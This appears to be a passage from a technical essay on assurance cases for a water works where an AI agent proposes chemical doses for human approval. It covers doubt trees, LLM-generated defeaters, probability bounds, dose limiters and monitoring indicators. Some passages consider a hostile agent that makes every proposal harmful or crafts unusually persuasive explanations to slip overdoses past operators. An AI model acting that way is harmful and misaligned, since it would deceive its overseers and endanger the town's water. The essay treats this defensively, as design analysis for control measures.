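### A tree of doubts for the water works

The top claim is that the gate will execute no harmful dose this year. The first level of doubt is that H, A or N is false. The table adds a second level, which lists narrower ways each premise could fail, and a third, which lists reasons to doubt the evidence against those failures. "Shrinks" means the owner can reduce the doubt but can't remove it.

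| Premise | Narrower doubt | Doubt about the evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | The screen cuts off part of the dose | The layout has changed since the inspection | Closed: engineers inspect every new layout |
| H | Operators sign without reading | Operators recognise the hidden tests | Shrinks with more realistic tests |
| H | Operators miss more at the end of a night shift | Few tests took place at that hour | Shrinks with more tests at that hour |
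| H | The agent writes a more persuasive explanation than any in the tests | Testers can't try every explanation | Open |
| A | The gate accepts an expired key | Engineers tested an older version of the gate | Closed: they repeat the test on the installed version |
| A | Someone forges a signature | Whoever found an attack kept it secret | Shrinks if the gate requires signatures from two schemes |
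| A | A thief steals the key | Thieves may have more time than hired testers | Shrinks as engineers block the routes that testers find |
| A | A member of staff misuses the key | An honest record doesn't exclude a first offence | Open |
| N | The water's acidity leaves the modelled range | The meter is faulty | Closed: the gate requires two different meters to agree |
| N | The factory's solvent reaches the reservoir | The detector misses low concentrations | Shrinks with laboratory samples |
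| N | The water contains something nobody has considered | The laboratory tests only for listed substances | Open |

Each premise also needs an undercutting doubt, which is that the list of ways it could fail may be incomplete. The last row already states this doubt for N. H and A each need one more open entry, which brings the total to 13 doubts, of which the owner has removed 3.

Testing ten kinds of invalid key instead of the expired key would raise the score to 12 out of 22 without resolving any of the open doubts. Goodenough and colleagues accept that a count should reflect that some doubts are more likely or more important than others, but they hadn't settled how.

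Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, offer a way to grade how far a doubt has been reduced. They use four levels of confidence (unknown, low, moderate and high) and state which combinations of evidence justify each level. In their example of a sorting program, code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it has no defects, and a formal proof would raise this to high. The levels are still judgements, but the owner could decide in advance that hidden tests on quiet days justify only low confidence in the operator, and that moderate confidence requires tests with several alarms sounding.

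Sometimes evidence confirms a doubt instead of removing it. If an operator misses a hidden test, the owner has four options, which follow the list in Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*:

- Fix the system, for example by redesigning the screen.
- Restrict the claim, for example to day shifts.
- Show that the evidence is wrong, perhaps because the planted dose was harmless.
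- Accept lower confidence.

A restricted claim can be too weak to use. The owner could limit the claim to days when the river contains only listed substances, but the town drinks the water on other days too.

The order of work can also strongly affect how long people take to gain confidence in a case or discover that it fails, as Barrett and colleagues note. At the water works, it makes sense to start with the agent's persuasiveness, because if that forces the owner to redesign the approval process, any time already spent inspecting the present screen will have been wasted.

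### Exact defeaters and the case for a positive argument

Assurance 2.0 can represent eliminative argumentation, although its developers prefer to argue for claims directly. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes exploratory defeaters from exact ones. An exploratory defeater raises a concern about some part of the case. If the concern is justified, the affected claim becomes "unsupported" rather than false, because the concern may not contradict it directly. An exact defeater is the negation of a claim, so refuting it proves the claim.

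Their example is a newly installed electric light. A positive argument is that the light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. An exploratory defeater is the objection that one of these parts may soon fail, which leads to an added claim about how long the light will last. An eliminative argument would start from the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and refute each possible fault.

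That last step is easy to get wrong. A broken bulb makes the light faulty, but a sound bulb doesn't show that the light works. Inferring "not B" from "A implies B" and "not A" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues don't let "false" pass automatically from subclaims to the claim above them. Refuting the faults $D_1,\dots,D_n$ is enough only if every way for the light to be faulty is on the list:

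$$\text{faulty} \Rightarrow (D_1 \vee \dots \vee D_n).$$

This is logically equivalent to

$$(\neg D_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg D_n) \Rightarrow \text{not faulty},$$

which is the step that a positive argument uses. Both forms therefore rely on the same premise, that the list is complete. The choice between them is about how people think and what a reviewer needs to read.

Bloomfield and colleagues value negative arguments as a defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. But they want the finished case to be a constructive argument for safety, and quote a colleague's remark that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". Refuted defeaters can stay as commentary, which the software can hide.

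A positive argument is probably easier for a reviewer to follow. But for H, A and N, the reviewer also needs to know how hard people looked for problems, and the doubts they refuted are much of the evidence for that. Gohar and colleagues argue that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. The owner can meet both needs by submitting the positive argument along with all the doubts.

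### Doubts that nobody has thought of

Elimination is only as good as the list of doubts, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to distrust such lists in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). His argument concerns scientific theories:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals.
2. This is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible rivals.
3. In the past they usually hadn't. Later scientists took seriously theories that had never occurred to their predecessors.
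4. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.

Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces it to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could ever claim that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes it as combining two older arguments. One is that the same data can fit several theories. The other is that many past successful theories turned out to be false, so today's may be false too.

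The Wi-Fi proof is an example from security engineering, since twelve years passed before anyone disclosed the flaw that its model had left out.

Stanford accepts that elimination usually works in everyday life, where people can think of most of the likely explanations. Someone who has searched their coat, bag and car without finding their keys can reasonably conclude that the keys are in the house. Some doubts at the water works are similar. For example, the gate has a few hundred lines of code, so engineers can list every condition under which it accepts a key. The contents of a river and the methods that future attackers might use are much more like the cases that concern Stanford, where people are likely to miss some of the possibilities.

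Every kind of safety argument can miss doubts. Eliminative argumentation at least makes this problem explicit, but that doesn't add the missing doubts to the list. Diemert and colleagues say that listing doubts only changes the question to "Have all doubts been identified?" They would answer with a further argument, for example that experienced people used a systematic method, and they expect some doubt to remain even then. The practical problem is finding more of the doubts that people could have thought of.

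### Asking people for doubts

Confirmation bias is one reason why lists of doubts are short. Diemert and colleagues quote the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

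Asking people to argue that a system is *unsafe* uses the same bias to find problems. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes this approach at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six assurance cases for the system, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification it used eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. It couldn't fix some of them immediately, and sent the certification body thirteen formal requests with plans for resolving them.

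Much of the difference came from asking people for exceptions instead of asking them to confirm a claim. Programmers had always said yes when asked whether they followed the rule about publishing the results of automatic code checks. Then the safety team asked whether they could think of a time when someone hadn't followed it. Some replied that people published the results with the first version of a change but not always with later versions. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

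Another doubt remained open about how QNX tests its system by deliberately introducing faults. The team couldn't show that these faults resemble the random errors that occur in real use, so the company set about making the tests more realistic.

Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found all the problems described, though they hadn't. The company also didn't have a comparison team examine the 2018 system the old way, so some of the improvement may have come from a fresh look. The programmers already knew about the missing check results, so the inverted question brought out a doubt they hadn't voiced rather than one they hadn't thought of. That is still very useful for H, because an operator who answers yes to "Do you read every proposal?" may have more to say when asked "When did you last approve one without reading it?"

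Reviewers with different backgrounds can extend the list, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many doubts are missing. Suppose a chemist lists 20 doubts and a night-shift operator lists 15, with 10 in common. The operator found half of the chemist's doubts. If the two worked independently and all doubts are equally easy to find, the operator's 15 are probably about half of all the doubts, so there are about 30 in total. Together they found 25, which leaves about 5 missing. The real number is probably higher, because some doubts are much harder to think of than others.

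Checklists bring in doubts that other people have already had, often after an accident. One systematic method is to go through a system's components and ask how each could fail. Gohar and colleagues have published a reusable collection of defeaters. A checklist can remind the owner of a danger discovered at another water works, but not of one that nobody has discovered yet.

### Doubts written by language models

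Language models can produce long lists of doubts with little human effort. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) evaluated 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial assurance cases. One was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams. Millet, Diemert and colleagues had written the CERN case as an eliminative argument with 509 nodes, so it already contained many doubts.

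Viger and colleagues found few significant hallucinations in GPT-4's output. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25 per cent of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or actual errors in the argument. That rate makes the defeaters worth reviewing if each takes a few minutes to read. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so newer models can probably do better.

A follow-up, *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, suggests that judging such doubts is harder than producing them. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed separate scores from 0 to 2 that two reviewers had given the same defeaters for how well they explained what was wrong, where, and why. One CERN defeater warned that the argument relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss. It scored 2 for "what" and "where" but only 1 for "why", because it assumed a fault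 without being specific.

Agreement between reviewers is partly luck, so Rohlinger and colleagues used a measure called Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75, or 56 per cent. Chance alone would give 57 per cent, so kappa was slightly negative, at −0.024. The highest of the six values, for "where" in the same case, was 0.442.

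These figures make the reviewers' ratings look less consistent than they were. Each reviewer gave at least two thirds of the cruise-control defeaters the top score for "why", and kappa tends to be low when nearly everything gets the same score. Even so, the two experts differed on 33 of 75 ratings, so their judgments can't provide a firm standard for what counts as a good doubt.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the rating, and it achieved an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of about 0.84. They appear to have counted a rating as correct if it matched either reviewer, which is easy when the reviewers disagree. The software scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer separately. It may help sort a long list of doubts, but it can't settle whether a doubt matters.

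None of this measures whether language models find doubts that people miss. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a critical review in slide form, counts six studies that tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters written by humans, and asks what the "right number" of defeaters would be. A model that perfectly matches a human list of defeaters adds nothing to it. A more informative test would use an old assurance case whose gap became known only after the model was trained, and check whether the model proposes the missing doubt.

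The owner of the water works should still ask several models for doubts, since even one good suggestion could make this worthwhile. The models should come from different developers than the agent, because a model from the same developer may overlook the same weaknesses in an explanation that the agent did.

### When to stop

People can question any piece of evidence, then question the answer, and so on forever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. This works well for the expired key, but what seems credible depends on who is judging. A team that has overlooked a danger will still think its list of doubts is complete.

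The owner could instead stop when several new reviewers in a row have nothing to add. Suppose six reviewers work independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular doubt. The chance that all six miss it is $0.7^6$, or about 12 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance of noticing it, that rises to about 94 per cent. Six reviews that add nothing are therefore decent evidence that no obvious doubt is missing, but almost no evidence about obscure ones.

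The same rule can't close every branch of the tree. After six reviewers have no more doubts to add about the screen, the owner can reasonably stop looking for ways it might mislead an operator. But the doubt about whether the river contains something nobody has considered should stay open, no matter how many people review it.

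## Limiting the harm if a premise is false

Some branches of the water works' tree of doubts remain unresolved after every test and review. The owner can limit the harm if one of those doubts proves justified, either by making the proof rely less on people or by adding equipment that stops a harmful dose anyway. To judge whether such a change is worth its cost, the owner needs to know how much doubt remains in total.

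### Adding up the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby use their three kinds of residual doubt to derive an upper limit on the chance that a case's top claim $C$ is false. Let $D$, $E$ and $I$ be the events that a doubt about deductiveness, evidence and an interior step, respectively, turns out to be justified.

1. If none of these has happened, the argument is a valid deduction from true statements, so $C$ is true.
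2. If $C$ is false, then at least one of them has happened.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

Therefore

$$P(\text{not } C) \le P(D) + P(E) + P(I).$$

Like the earlier bound for H, A and N, this one doesn't require the doubts to be independent. If two doubts overlap, the sum includes the overlap twice, which only makes the bound more conservative. Both bounds hold only if somebody has listed all the doubts.

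The sum can also be too cautious to be useful. In the cyberattack case that Barrett and colleagues studied, a dangerous AI function had to be out of service within a week. This required detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the system, with estimated confidence of 48, 81 and 56 per cent. The doubts add up to 115 per cent, so the inequality gives no information. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that each estimate assumed the previous step had succeeded. The correct overall confidence is therefore their product, about 22 per cent.

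They no longer recommend adding doubts all the way up an argument as a general method. If every claim rests on four others and each claim at the bottom carries 1 per cent doubt, the total is 4 per cent one level up, then 16, then 64, and it reaches 100 at the fourth level. The method also ignores whether a claim needs all its subclaims or has some to make up for the weaknesses of others. The gate's theorem needs H, A and N together, so adding their doubts is still appropriate there.

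Few owners can put a reliable probability on every doubt, so Assurance 2.0 also sorts doubts by risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by consequences:

- A significant doubt poses a risk above the owner's threshold by itself.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed it together.
- A negligible doubt is so slight that even many of the same kind stay below the threshold.

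Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call a group of minor doubts "manageable" if its total risk is below the threshold. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain in a finished assurance case. The case's author must justify how the doubts are classified, considering the chance that the classification is wrong and the worst that could result.

Suppose the threshold at the water works is the owner's target, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful dose in a year. Engineers find valves with hand-written labels, and judge that each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a harmful dose in a year. Ten such valves add at most 1 in 2,000, half the target. A hundred could add 1 in 200, five times the target, even though the risk from each valve is the same. The owner should therefore count the minor doubts of each kind, and replace all the hand-written labels if there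 are too many.

### When doubt about a premise dominates

A false top claim doesn't always lead to harm. To connect the two, suppose an argument shows that a system fails with probability at most $y$ on each demand, meaning each occasion when it has to work. The argument depends on a premise, and the owner has doubt $x$ that this premise is true. In the worst case, the system always fails if the premise is false. The chance of failure on a demand is then at most

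$$x\times 1+(1-x)\times y = x+y-xy.$$

For the water works, a demand can be a whole year of operation. If the target is 0.001 and the argument gives $y=0.0001$, then

$$x \le \frac{0.001-0.0001}{1-0.0001}\approx 0.0009.$$

The owner must be about 99.91 per cent sure of the premise. Improving the argument hardly helps, because even a perfect argument ($y=0$) raises the permitted doubt about the premise only from about 0.0009 to 0.001. If the owner is 95 per cent sure of the premise, the bound is about 0.05 however small $y$ is.

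Bloomfield and Rushby show how two industries have dealt with this. In their simplified formula, the chance of failure is the chance that the system has a serious fault multiplied by the chance that it fails if it has one. Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that a fault was present and tested until they could put the second factor below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90 per cent confidence that there was no fault, testing to 1 in 100 would have given the same result. Aviation rules seem to assume that a faulty system will fail. Meeting the usual target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would then require 99.9999999 per cent confidence that there is no fault, which Bloomfield and Rushby call completely implausible.

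The owner can't become 99.91 per cent sure of H, but can change the assumption that failure is certain if H is false. If other equipment keeps the chance of harm below $z$ even when H is false, the bound becomes $xz+(1-x)y$. With $z=0.01$, the permitted doubt rises from 0.0009 to about 0.09, so the owner would need to be only about 91 per cent sure of H, which ordinary evidence can sometimes support.

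### The weakest premise that a proof needs

Before buying equipment, the owner should check whether the proof assumes more than it needs. Engineers often start from the written procedure and prove that the system is safe if everyone follows it. The proof may still hold if people break half the rules.

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, showed how a program can find the weakest assumption. This is the most permissive rule for a component's surroundings under which the component still meets its safety property. It is exact, in that every set of surroundings that obeys the rule is safe and every one that breaks it is not. The method works on a model with a finite number of states:

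1. Mark every state in which the component has violated the property.
2. Also mark each state from which the component could reach a violation by itself, since nothing outside could prevent it.
3. Forbid every outside action that could lead to a marked state. If an outsider can't tell which of several states the component is in, treat them all as marked if any one is.
4. Whatever the rule still permits is the weakest assumption.

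According to a later version of the work (Giannakopoulou, Pasareanu and Barringer, 2005), the component may be safe in every environment or unsafe in every environment, and otherwise the program produces the assumption.

For example, suppose three batches of an additive would be harmful in a mixing tank at the water works. The operator can add a batch or flush the tank, and the tank's controller sometimes adds a batch when the tank holds two. Step 1 marks the state with three batches, and step 2 marks the state with two, because the controller may add the third. The weakest assumption that prevents harm is that the operator never adds a second batch before flushing. The manual also tells the operator to wait an hour after each batch and sign a log, but the proof depends on neither. A premise about one action is easier to test than one that operators follow the whole manual.

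The same method can be applied to the gate, which carries out whatever the operator approves. If A and N hold, a harmful dose therefore reaches the town exactly when the operator approves one. H is already the weakest assumption about the operator that suffices for the proof, so the owner can't weaken it without changing the system.

### How far operators can depart from procedure

Comparing the procedure people are supposed to follow with the weakest assumption about their behaviour that still keeps the system safe shows how much human error a design tolerates. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of departures from expected behaviour under which the system still satisfies its safety property.

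The example resembles the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times the current, so a spreader must be in place to weaken the beam. The operator is supposed to press X or E to choose the mode, Enter to confirm it and B to fire. A program that checks every possible sequence in the model confirms that the machine is safe if operators follow these steps.

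Suppose an operator presses X by mistake, corrects it by moving the cursor up and pressing E, and then continues with Enter and B. If the operator presses B before the machine has finished changing mode, the machine fires the X-ray beam with the spreader out of the way. In Zhang and colleagues' redesign, B has no effect until the change is complete. Their tool compares the two designs and lists the sequences that are safe only in the new one, including this one. Checking only whether each design is safe under all behaviour would be less informative, because some other mistake might still make the new design unsafe, and the answer would then be no for both.

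The number of possible mistakes makes this difficult. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), whose examples include a voting machine and a medical pump, treats a mistake as an extra step in the model.

Even a small manufacturing example with six states and three actions has 101 possible extra steps, so there are $2^{101}$ combinations. Most are physically impossible, such as one in which a machine delivers a part it never received.

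In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to propose only realistic extra steps, then checked every combination of them. For a model of the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 proposed nine steps, and the researchers judged six feasible. The machine tolerates seven of the nine, including repeated presses of Enter, but not choosing the mode a second time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 21 steps, eight of them feasible, and only six steps appeared on both lists. The number of combinations to check rises from 512 with nine proposals to about 2 million with 21. For a communication protocol, Claude proposed 168 steps, and the check hadn't finished after 24 hours.

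The guarantee covers only the mistakes on the list, so this method also relies on a premise like N.

At the water works, the method works for mistakes in using the screen. For example, the agent might revise a proposal while the operator is reading it, so that the operator's signature applies to the new version. A checker could find this sequence, and engineers could prevent it by making each signature cover the exact text on display. But no model of the screen can show whether the operator will recognise a harmful dose, so the owner needs a barrier for that part of H.

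### A dose limiter for the water works

Suppose, to keep the example simple, that all 20 harmful proposals a year are overdoses. The owner installs a dose limiter, a separate device between the gate and the pumps that shuts a valve if a dose is too large. The operator's measured miss rate is 1 in 100, and the limiter fails at most once in 400 demands. A demand here is an overdose that the operator has approved. The expected numbers per year are

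$$20\times\frac{1}{100}=0.2 \text{ harmful approvals}, \qquad 0.2\times\frac{1}{400}=0.0005 \text{ harmful doses}.$$

The chance of at least one harmful dose can't exceed the expected number of such doses, so it is at most 1 in 2,000. This is half the owner's target, which leaves the other half for A and N. Without the limiter, the chance was 18 per cent.

By the rule of three, 1,200 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 400. If each automatic trial takes a minute, the engineers need 20 hours. Relying on the operator alone would have required 60,000 trials without a failure, so the engineers now depend on two modest figures instead of one that nobody could establish.

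Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the limiter works as well on the overdoses that operators approve as it did in the trials. Suppose the limiter and the operator's screen use the same chlorine meter, and the meter reads low. The operator sees a good reason to add chlorine, and the limiter calculates that there is room for it. In the worst case, the limiter fails only on overdoses that the operator also misses, so both fail on 1 in 400 harmful proposals. The expected number of harmful doses then rises to 0.05 a year, a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent.

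In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing leaves 5 per cent doubt about a claim and a separate analysis leaves 10 per cent. Together they leave only 0.5 per cent if their weaknesses are independent. But if the owner is only 90 per cent sure of that independence, overall confidence falls to 89.5 per cent. A separate meter for the limiter may therefore be worth more than another thousand trials.

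The limiter might also pass every trial and then do nothing in service, perhaps because somebody left it in test mode. All 0.2 harmful approvals a year would then become harmful doses. Even if A and N were certain, the chance of such a failure would have to be below about 1 in 400 to meet the target. A daily check that the limiter blocks a simulated overdose would reduce this risk.

With the limiter, doubt about the operator matters much less. If the measured miss rate were worthless and the operator approved all 20 overdoses, the limiter would still reduce the expected number to 0.05. The owner could accept about a 1 per cent chance of the operator failing in this way and still meet the target, if nothing else used up the remaining allowance.

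### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

The calculation still assumes that operators do as well on untested kinds of overdose as on tested ones. Analysts can show how much depends on such an assumption by using partial identification, a statistical approach developed by the economist Charles Manski. They first report every conclusion that the data allow without the assumption, then show how the range narrows as they strengthen the assumption. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

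Suppose the hidden tests covered the kinds of overdose that make up 12 of the 20 each year, and operators missed 1 in 100 of those. Let $u$ be their unknown miss rate for the other eight. The overall miss rate is

$$0.6\times 0.01+0.4\times u.$$

With the limiter in place, three assumptions about $u$ lead to these results:

| Assumption about untested kinds | Overall miss rate | Expected harmful doses a year |
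|---|---|---|
| Operators miss the same share as of tested kinds | 1% | 0.0005 |
| They miss at most five times that share | 0.6% to 2.6% | 0.0003 to 0.0013 |
| None | 0.6% to 40.6% | 0.0003 to 0.0203 |

The target of 0.001 lies inside the last two ranges, so the data alone don't show whether the plant meets it. The owner can also solve for the largest $u$ at which the plant still meets the target, which is 3.5 per cent if A and N are ignored. A reviewer may find it easier to judge whether operators could miss 1 in 29 unfamiliar overdoses than whether they do exactly as well on them as in the tests.

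The weakest-assumption method holds fixed the conclusion that the system is safe and finds how far the premise can be relaxed without changing it. This suits premises about which actions people take. Partial identification, which relaxes the premise and reports how far the conclusion can move, suits premises about rates. The resulting range can be too wide to support a decision, as in the last row, but reporting a single figure would only hide that.

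### Attackers and physical caps

All these figures are averages over ordinary mistakes, so they don't apply to an attacker who chooses doses deliberately. Suppose the limiter fails because of a rounding error that affects one dose size in 400. A random overdose has a 1 in 400 chance of being that size, but an attacker who discovers the error can choose that size every time, which raises the limiter's failure rate to 100 per cent. The 1,200 trials can't be relied on to catch the error, because even if each used a random size, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all of them missed it.

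Repetition helps an attacker even if the failures are random. A thief with the operator's key can skip the operator and send overdoses straight to the gate. If the limiter fails once in 400 attempts, 1,200 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A hostile agent could do damage without stealing anything, by making all 2,000 of its proposals harmful instead of 20. At the same miss rates, that would cause 0.05 harmful doses a year, 50 times the target. The agent would probably also choose the explanations most likely to persuade operators, so the real figure could be much higher.

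The limiter could lock itself after three blocked doses. A thief would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of success if the limiter's failures were random. But the lock wouldn't stop somebody who already knew the faulty dose size, and it would let anyone with the key halt the plant.

A physical cap works differently, because it limits the damage from any sequence of commands. Suppose the plant's mixing tank holds 5 million litres of water, normally with 0.9 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the upper limit is 2. The owner replaces the large chlorine store beside the pumps with a small supply tank that holds 5 kilograms. If a thief empties it all at once, the chlorine level rises by

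$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000\text{ mg}}{5{,}000{,}000\text{ litres}}=1\text{ mg per litre},$$

to 1.9, which is still within the limit. Sending the command a thousand times makes no difference, because the tank is empty after the first. The calculation takes over-approximation to its limit by letting the agent, the operator and the thief do anything at all through the gate. It needs no miss rate, and no estimate of the attacker's skill or budget. The FAA required a similar change to the Boeing 737 MAX when it limited how far the software could move the stabiliser.

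With the cap, staff must refill the supply tank almost every time the water in the mixing tank is replaced, because each 5 million litres uses 4.5 kilograms of chlorine at 0.9 milligrams per litre. The cap protects the town only from too much chlorine. If a thief empties the supply early, the next water gets no disinfectant, so the plant also needs a meter that closes the outlet when the chlorine is too low.

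### Premises that the barriers add

Each barrier replaces a premise about people with several about equipment and routine. Most of the new ones are easier to check:

| Barrier | New premise | How the owner can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter | It fails at most once in 400 times on overdoses that operators approve | 1,200 clean trials that include overdoses operators approved in hidden tests |
| Limiter | It shares no meter, power supply or network with the gate or the screen | Trace the wiring and the data |
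| Limiter | Nobody changes its limit without permission | Only partly, since this is another premise about attackers |
| Supply tank | It holds no more than 5 kilograms of chlorine | Measure the tank and the strength of the solution |
| Supply tank | The chlorine mixes with all 5 million litres | Add a harmless dye and measure how it spreads at different flows |
| Supply tank | Nobody refills it before the water has been replaced | Put a timed lock on the refill valve |

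The mixing premise needs particular care because if the chlorine reached only a million litres before flowing to the town, the level in that water would rise by 5 milligrams per litre, far above the limit. The refill premise also brings back a small part of A, because a thief might trick staff into opening the lock. But the thief would have to deceive people at the plant again for every 5 kilograms, instead of sending one message.

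N is still needed, because the limiter's definition of an overdose and the calculation for the supply tank both come from the plant model. If the limiter uses up half of the target and the owner allocates the other half to N, the chance that a proposal arrives in a state outside the model must be no more than 1 in 4 million, half of what was allowed when N had the whole target. The supply tank at least limits how much chlorine can react with an unexpected solvent, but whether 5 kilograms is little enough depends on the solvent.

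## Watching premises in service and deciding what to accept

The limiter and the small supply tank let the water works survive some failures of H and A, but nobody can confirm in advance that H, A or N will hold. The owner can still watch for signs that a premise has failed or soon will. The amount of doubt the owner can reasonably accept depends partly on how early those signs would appear.

### Indicators, thresholds and actions

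To watch a premise, its owner needs an indicator, which is something observable that would probably change if the premise failed. The owner also needs a threshold and an action to take when the indicator crosses it.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, makes "safety performance indicators" part of the assurance case. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and relates to a particular claim. Suppose a case claims that a car misses at most one pedestrian in a million. If road data show a higher rate, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to respond, even if there hasn't been an accident. A general figure such as kilometres between accidents wouldn't show which claim was false.

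RAND, an American research institute, developed a similar method, assumption-based planning, for the US Army. Planners look for assumptions that are load-bearing (the plan must change if they fail) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime). They choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption becoming more vulnerable. They also plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails. At the water works, training operators is a shaping action for H, and installing the limiter is a hedging action.

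Signposts can give early warning. A chemical company might apply for planning permission two years before its new factory could spill anything into the river. But the warning helps with N only if somebody has thought of factories as a danger and reads the applications.

The owner should decide in advance how to respond to a warning because people can easily explain one away. The Lion Air crew that landed safely in 2018 had not responded as Boeing assumed, yet the airline kept the aircraft in service and it crashed on its next flight.

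People also have to be able to tell when something has crossed the threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the AI models Anthropic had in July posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful if experts can still disagree months later about whether it was crossed.

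### Three indicators for the water works

The owner could start with these:

| Premise | Indicator | Threshold | Action | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Planted harmful proposals that operators approve | Two in a year | Suspend the agent until engineers find the cause | About four months, if operators start missing 1 in 10 |
| A | Approvals in the gate's log that aren't on the operator's own list | One | Shut the gate and cancel the key | Up to a day |
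| N | Substances in the monthly laboratory sample that the plant model omits | One | Close the outlet and use the storage tank | Up to a month, plus the time for analysis |

The threshold for H is two misses because a good operator sometimes misses a planted proposal. With 60 planted proposals a year and a true miss rate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one miss is 45 per cent, but the chance of two or more is only 12 per cent.

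A warning prevents harm only if

$$\text{detection delay}+\text{response time}<\text{time until the harm is irreversible}.$$

Suppose water takes eight hours to flow from the pumps to the first house. If staff compare the lists once a day, they may discover a forged approval 16 hours after people start drinking the water. If a program compares the lists every hour and the outlet closes within half an hour, staff can stop the water before it reaches the first house.

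The indicator for N is far too slow. A solvent that stays in the river for a week has about a 1 in 4 chance of being there on the day of the monthly sample, and the results arrive after people have drunk the water. Some waterworks keep mussels in the incoming water because mussels close their shells in response to many pollutants, including some that no meter there can detect. The closed shells give a warning within hours, but not for a substance that harms people slowly and doesn't disturb mussels.

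For H, harm may come before any warning. Operators receive 20 real harmful proposals a year and 60 planted ones. If they become careless and are equally likely to miss either kind, the first one they miss has a $20/80$ chance of being real. Without a limiter, the first sign of trouble would then be a harmful dose in 1 case out of 4. To reduce this to 1 in 100, the owner would have to plant 1,980 harmful proposals a year, about as many as all the genuine proposals the agent makes.

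The limiter helps much more. It stops all but about 1 in 400 of the overdoses that operators approve, and each one it stops is also a warning about H. The chance that the first missed proposal harms the town is then

$$\frac{20}{80}\times\frac{1}{400}=\frac{1}{1600}.$$

This works only if somebody reads the limiter's log. It also assumes that the limiter and the operators don't fail on the same overdoses.

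### Betting against exchangeability

The estimates of how often something new will happen assumed exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues devised a way to test this assumption as cases arrive, by betting against it with imaginary money. At the water works, it could use the errors in the predicted chlorine levels:

1. Start with £1.
2. Before each dose, bet that the next prediction error will be among the largest tenth of all errors so far.
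3. If it is, multiply the money by 3. Otherwise, multiply it by $7/9$.

If the errors are exchangeable, the bet is fair (ignoring ties and rounding), because

$$0.1\times 3+0.9\times\frac{7}{9}=1.$$

Mathematicians call the running total in a fair game a martingale. If the total can't go below zero, the chance that it *ever* grows from £1 to £100 is at most 1 in 100. Engineers can therefore check the total after every dose without increasing the risk of a false alarm, which isn't true of most ordinary statistical tests.

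Suppose a flood changes the river, and every second error is now among the largest tenth. If the first error is large, the total in pounds goes 3, 2.3, 7, 5.4, 16, 13, 38, 30, 89, 69, 207. It passes £100 at the eleventh dose, after about two days.

The alarm takes much longer to sound if the flood comes after a long quiet period. While the errors are exchangeable, the total typically shrinks by about 11 per cent per dose, to around a thousandth of a penny after 100 doses. The alarm then takes about 38 doses to sound instead of 11. After a quiet year it would take more than 500, or over three months.

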